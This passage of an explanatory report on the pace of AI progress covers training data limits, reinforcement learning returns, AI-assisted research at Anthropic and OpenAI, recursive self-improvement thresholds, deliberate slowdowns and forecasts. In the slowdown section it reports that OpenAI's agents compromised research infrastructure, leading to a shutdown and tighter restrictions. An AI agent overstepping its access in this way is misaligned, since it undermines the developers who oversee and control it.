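The recent acceleration is a bigger problem for the model. Under the model's own parameter values, a four-month doubling time would require compute to grow about 10x a year, but OpenAI's compute grew about 4x in both 2024 and 2025. Unless METR's newer figures are badly off, something else must have contributed, and reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate. The model also assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up software progress without more chips.

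### Text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast in *Will we run out of data?* that developers' training datasets would become as large as the entire stock of public human-written text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 5 on more than 10 trillion tokens, but this is only a minimum, so it doesn't show how close the company is to using the whole stock.

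The compute forecast gives a better estimate of the demand for text. Under the usual reading of the Chinchilla study, a developer should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. On that basis, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 40 trillion tokens, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP about 800 trillion, almost three times the estimated stock. A developer could train a larger model on fewer tokens, but it would be less capable for the same compute.

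Training on the same text again helps, though each repeat improves the model less. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for some repetition, so more repetition can't add much to it.

Synthetic data is more promising, and developers already use a lot of it. It works best when they can filter out bad examples, as DeepSeek did with R1's reasoning data. Without such a check, a model trained on it may only reproduce what another model has already learned, including its mistakes. Patel and Han's experiment suggests that better-chosen data can replace a good deal of compute, but it used small models. The missing evidence is a comparison at frontier scale between synthetic text and the same amount of new human writing.

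So far, a shortage of text hasn't visibly slowed progress at the frontier, since the best ECI score was still on its straight-line trend when GPT-6 Astra came out. The forecast could still be right, because its range runs to 2032. Developers have also moved much of their effort into post-training, where text from the web matters less.

### Reinforcement learning

The compute used for reinforcement learning can grow very quickly at first. If it takes 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it tenfold and add only 9% to the total cost. The next tenfold increase adds 90% of the original budget, and the one after that adds 900%. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can't grow much faster than the developer's total compute.

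Reinforcement learning yields less information per unit of compute as tasks get longer. In pre-training, the model learns from every token. With a pass-or-fail grade, an entire attempt gives at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, however long it is. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, an attempt gives 0.08 bits on average.

An attempt of 1,000 tokens therefore gives at most a thousandth of a bit per token, and one of a million tokens at most a millionth. The philosopher Toby Ord uses this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and estimates that the new method reduces the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

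Some bits are more useful than others, however. Learning that a week-long plan failed may help a model more than learning the next word of a web page. Grading steps separately with a rubric also gets more information from each attempt.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also tried to measure the returns, using OpenAI's charts of o1's performance on the AIME mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute for answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. If each 100-fold increase in training adds the same number of points, matching the first gain would take 10,000 times as much training. Ord concludes that future gains will mostly require models to produce far more reasoning tokens, which costs money every time someone uses them.

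One possible reason for the weaker returns is that reinforcement learning makes answers longer. If the average answer becomes ten times as long, 100 times the compute produces only ten times as many attempts.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how much these charts show. They contain few points, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost. In another study, at much smaller scale, a better algorithm more than doubled the gain from each increase in compute.

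Epoch AI also argues that high running costs don't last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on the FrontierMath test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This helps customers who can wait, but the first model to reach a new level may still be expensive to run and take chips away from training.

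The objections are good reasons to distrust the 10,000x figure, but they don't affect Ord's simpler point that growth from a very small base has to end. If returns were already falling sharply, progress on the ECI should have slowed after the first reasoning models, and by September 2026 it hadn't. However, developers were also increasing all their other inputs, so the index can't show what reinforcement learning would achieve alone.

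### Whether experts can keep up with the models

Reinforcement learning also needs tasks that the newest model can't yet do reliably. Suppose that writing a task and its grader takes an expert as long as doing the task. At $100 an hour, $1 billion buys 1.25 million eight-hour tasks. If the time horizon doubles every four months and task length keeps pace, the same budget buys about 156,000 tasks a year later, at 64 hours each, and fewer than 20,000 the year after. The budget would have to grow 8x a year to keep the number of tasks constant, which is faster than compute is growing.

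This is an argument rather than a measurement, and developers have several ways to avoid the problem it describes. They can reuse tasks, have models draft them, or buy records of projects people have finished. A model may also learn to do long tasks partly by becoming more reliable at short ones, so it may need fewer long examples.

There is little evidence on whether expert labour is scarce. The people Epoch AI interviewed in the industry said experts were fairly easy to find and that quality was the bigger problem. Published pay rates mostly cover a single point in time, so they can't show whether the best specialists are becoming harder to hire. However, timing skilled people on METR's longer tasks is costly, which suggests that expert labour could become a constraint.

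Judging models' work may also become harder. Anthropic's and Meta's early reward models became less accurate as the answers they compared improved or became more alike. Those studies mostly had ordinary raters judge chatbot answers, so they don't show when specialists would become unable to judge expert work. In Hong's tests on real Epoch AI tasks, people could still tell that the newest models fell short of an employee's standard, so people can still give useful corrections on at least that kind of work.

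Better experts can't remove the wait for results. Cursor usually knows within an hour whether a programmer has kept an edit, but a business plan may take a year to succeed or fail. Drugs take longer still, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* points out that any drug approved by 2030 is already in development. If each round of training depended on a result that took a month, 20 successive rounds would take 20 months, however many chips the developer owned. A simulation could give an answer sooner, but someone would still have to check it against real results.

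## AI-assisted research, deliberate slowdowns and forecasts of the pace

Developers need time to obtain chips, text and expert labour, but they already have the models they have trained. If those models do some of the work of building their successors, progress could outpace growth in the resources developers buy. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

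### How developers measure AI's share of the work

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The 80% figure covers only finished code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have given an estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

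In September Anthropic published a broader measure, which rates whole tasks instead of counting lines. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method, which uses a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL4 the AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work was at AL5.

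To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 specific task types at the bottom. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so the index rests on Claude's judgment of its own role. The index also doesn't measure how much each task matters, so if Claude leads a quarter of the work, it may not be contributing a quarter of the progress.

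OpenAI used a different measure, the time its agents spend running, when it announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks at a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. This total includes agent time whether or not the work leads to an improvement.

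OpenAI's agents also needed a lot of help. Over six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI set and defined the goal and measured the result itself, so its claim to have reached the goal is weaker evidence than these details.

### Why more code doesn't mean equally faster progress

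Suppose coding takes up half of a 100-day project and AI makes it ten times faster. The coding now takes five days, but the other work still takes 50, so the whole project is only 1.8 times faster. The general rule, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

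| Share of the work affected | Overall speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 5x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 20x |

At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and thinks computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles shrink.

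People also do more of the work that AI has made easier. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of software errors at Anthropic. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done work like this. The fixes were useful, but a job that nobody had thought worth doing is probably less valuable than four years of an engineer's normal work.

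Estimates of the real gain vary widely. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the rise in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that if each line is as useful as before, the increase still implies that researchers' total output has more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Surveys give similar numbers, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent said that Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, had quadrupled their output. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and answer categories. In a separate survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

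METR has also run experiments in which open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without. In early 2025, they took 19% longer with AI. In a follow-up (METR, 2026), developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both results are consistent with no effect. METR suspects these figures miss large gains among the developers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment.

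Tests of research skill are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But the starting code in this test leaves a lot of room for improvement. METR set a harder test, in which its agents started from a version of a similar program that people had already improved dozens of times. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement from there takes a person about 16 hours. The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions to the program.

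Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. The developer gets a burst of easy gains, which continues only if each new model can reach higher than the last.

Anthropic has some evidence on whether Claude's judgment is also improving. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A Claude judge, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, the researcher had chosen well, and the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be good at catching researchers' mistakes but not yet better than they are at choosing a direction.

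### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Whether "recursive self-improvement" has begun depends partly on the definition. METR (2026) notes that some people use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no human involvement. It is clearly under way by the loosest definition but not by the strictest, since Claude did none of Anthropic's measured research without people.

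Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask a more useful question, which is whether progress would keep accelerating if a developer stopped adding staff and chips. In their model it would if:

a × b × c > 1

- a is the growth in software efficiency divided by the growth in research effort, both on a log scale. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because they estimate that each has roughly tripled every year.
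- b is the proportional rise in research effort when models gain one ECI point.
- c is the number of ECI points gained when effective compute grows 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural log scale). They estimate it at 6.5.

The condition therefore holds if each ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15%. To see how close the industry is, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave no clear benefit at the start and took the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff at face value. That works out at 9% a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), whereas 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold gain. They conclude that AI progress wasn't yet sustaining itself, but they think the benefit per point is rising.

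The threshold is much less certain than the comparison of 15% with 9% suggests. If software efficiency grows 10x a year, which was Anson Ho's best guess, a rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated benefit. But Ho and colleagues' comparison of Llama models implies that c is nearer 4 than 6.5, which raises the threshold to about 26%. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and changing a single input can reverse its conclusion.

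Anthropic's own threshold is simpler. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration.

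The main outside evidence that Anthropic's pace has doubled is still METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on the company's version of the ECI. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Rodriguez adds that METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these could explain why it had lasted.

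Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they are right, research sped up far less than their productivity rose. If AI makes about half of the work 12 times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.9 times. The gap would be explained just as well if staff exaggerated their productivity.

A few months earlier, staff had estimated the gain from Mythos 5 at half that. If their productivity doubled between the two models, and the newer one is less than about five ECI points better, productivity rose by more than 15% per point. But the newer model's score isn't public, and METR's numbers come from interviews and informal Slack polls. Staff productivity is also only one part of research effort, because experiments need chips too.

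Some researchers suspect that compute explains more of the acceleration than METR allows. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, relays the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It is still unclear how much Anthropic gained from having more chips for experiments, and outsiders can't check because of the company's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

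METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible obstacles, including a shortage of data. If most software progress comes from better data, as Millidge argues, AI would have to write good tasks and graders as well as faster code. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may be able to do this, which would automate some of the work that developers now buy from experts.

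AI assistance is probably speeding up at least one leading developer. Outsiders, and perhaps the developers themselves, do not yet know whether the effect is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without adding more and more chips and people.

### Choosing to go slower

Developers can also slow down on purpose, as OpenAI did in 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the system it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on the model Astra to more secure environments after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities.

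The August restrictions slowed work on Astra-class models much more than they slowed OpenAI's research as a whole. In the week after the restrictions, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The figures cover a single week and one kind of training, so they don't show what would happen during a longer pause.

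The effect of a short pause is also too small to see in the release record. At the ECI's recent rate of progress, two weeks without improvement would leave the top score about half a point lower than it would otherwise be, which is well within the margin of error.

Anthropic also paused some of its training in 2026, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. But customers got an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra came out.

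Several leading figures want a longer and broader slowdown. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the industry in an essay published on 12 September to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

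A slowdown is much harder to arrange than to agree to. Anthropic argues that a meaningful pause would need several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and prove that they had stopped. They would have to decide in advance what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, so a developer could secretly continue and take the lead.

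A different company takes the lead on the ECI about every six weeks, so a developer that paused alone for two months could easily lose first place. Anthropic acknowledges that a pause by one company would mostly change which company was in front.

So far the calls for restraint haven't visibly slowed public releases. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new versions of their flagship models within ten weeks of Amodei's essay. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's main index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The release dates can't show whether there would have been more releases, or bigger ones, without the calls.

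The clearest practical result has been closer outside scrutiny. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). This should give outsiders a better idea of how fast Anthropic is moving, but it doesn't slow the company down, and the access depends on Anthropic's cooperation.

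If progress depends on ever more compute, local opposition to data centres could slow it more than a company's promise to slow down. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters rarely predict the same event, so their dates and probabilities can't simply be averaged. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, gave odds that AI would be able to build its own successor. In an August 2025 pilot study, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) about a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute.

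| Forecast | Method | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Extending a trend | AI can do tasks that take a person weeks | 2027, if the trend holds |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Extending an acceleration | Extreme superintelligence | Within a year, if the acceleration compounds |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Personal judgment | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | Personal judgment | AI could build its own successor unaided | 60% by the end of 2028 |
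| OpenAI, September 2026 | Company target | An automated researcher under human supervision | March 2028 |
| METR's panel, August 2025 | Survey | Effective compute grows three times as fast | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8%, by 2029 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | AI completes month-long software tasks half the time | 2033, if compute growth slows |

Anthropic's forecast is the easiest to reproduce. In early 2026, Anthropic's best model could handle 12-hour tasks. Doubling every four months would raise that eightfold in a year, to 96 hours, or more than two working weeks. This calculation applies to well-specified software tasks and assumes the doubling time stays constant.

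Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its Anthropic assessment, describes her one-year figure as a naive extrapolation. An example with invented numbers shows how the time could be so short. Suppose the score of a developer's models used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 30, and every further 15 points doubles the pace. The next 15 points take six months, the 15 after that take three, and the next 15 take six weeks. If this continued indefinitely, the steps would total 12 months, and the score would then be infinite. If each step makes research only 1.5 times faster, the total is 18 months. If further gains don't speed up research, the score keeps rising 30 points a year.

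No real process can follow the first of these paths to the end, so the important question is how far it gets before something interrupts it. METR's 1.9x estimate doesn't show which path Anthropic is on, because it compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate afterwards. However, METR concluded that AI's contribution was growing, which is some evidence for compounding.

Clark's 60% and the superforecasters' 8% conflict less than they seem to, because they are forecasts of different events. If chips were scarce, AI might become able to build its successor without the pace tripling. The pace could also triple while people still ran the research. Clark made his forecast nine months later, with more evidence of AI-assisted research, and he also works for a company whose value depends on rapid progress.

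The case for slower progress rests mostly on inputs. Whitfill and colleagues expected spending on compute to slow, and Toby Ord expects further gains from reasoning models to cost much more to run. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI progress might speed up on narrow, checkable problems long before AI gets better at taste or vision. Benchmark scores could then rise quickly while the rest of the economy changed much less.

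### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Predictions that capability would keep growing at its old rate have mostly been too low. By Anthropic's account, one of its models could do tasks of about an hour and a half in March 2025. If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months, the longest a year later would have been about five hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four, driven by reasoning models. Extending the older trend in a straight line would have underestimated later progress on all three.

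METR's panel may also have been too cautious. ECI points roughly track the logarithm of effective compute, so gaining points 1.9 times as fast means that effective compute is growing roughly 1.9 times as fast. By that estimate, Anthropic was almost halfway from no acceleration to threefold acceleration within 15 months of the survey. The experts and superforecasters can still be right, because their deadline is 2029 and METR's estimate covers only one company.

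*AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's scenario of how AI might automate its own development, has a mixed record. An early grading of its predictions found that progress was slower than the scenario predicted. After METR's November assessment, however, Zvi argued that AI was speeding up research several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Both could be right, because the scenario makes many different predictions. But if the speedup was only 1.3x, the bottom of METR's range, it might well be behind the timeline.

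Kokotajlo said in November that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all", which suggests that he had come to expect a later date. He returned to his original forecast after one partly redacted report, so he could easily change it again when Anthropic publishes the analysis of its own pace that McCandlish has promised.
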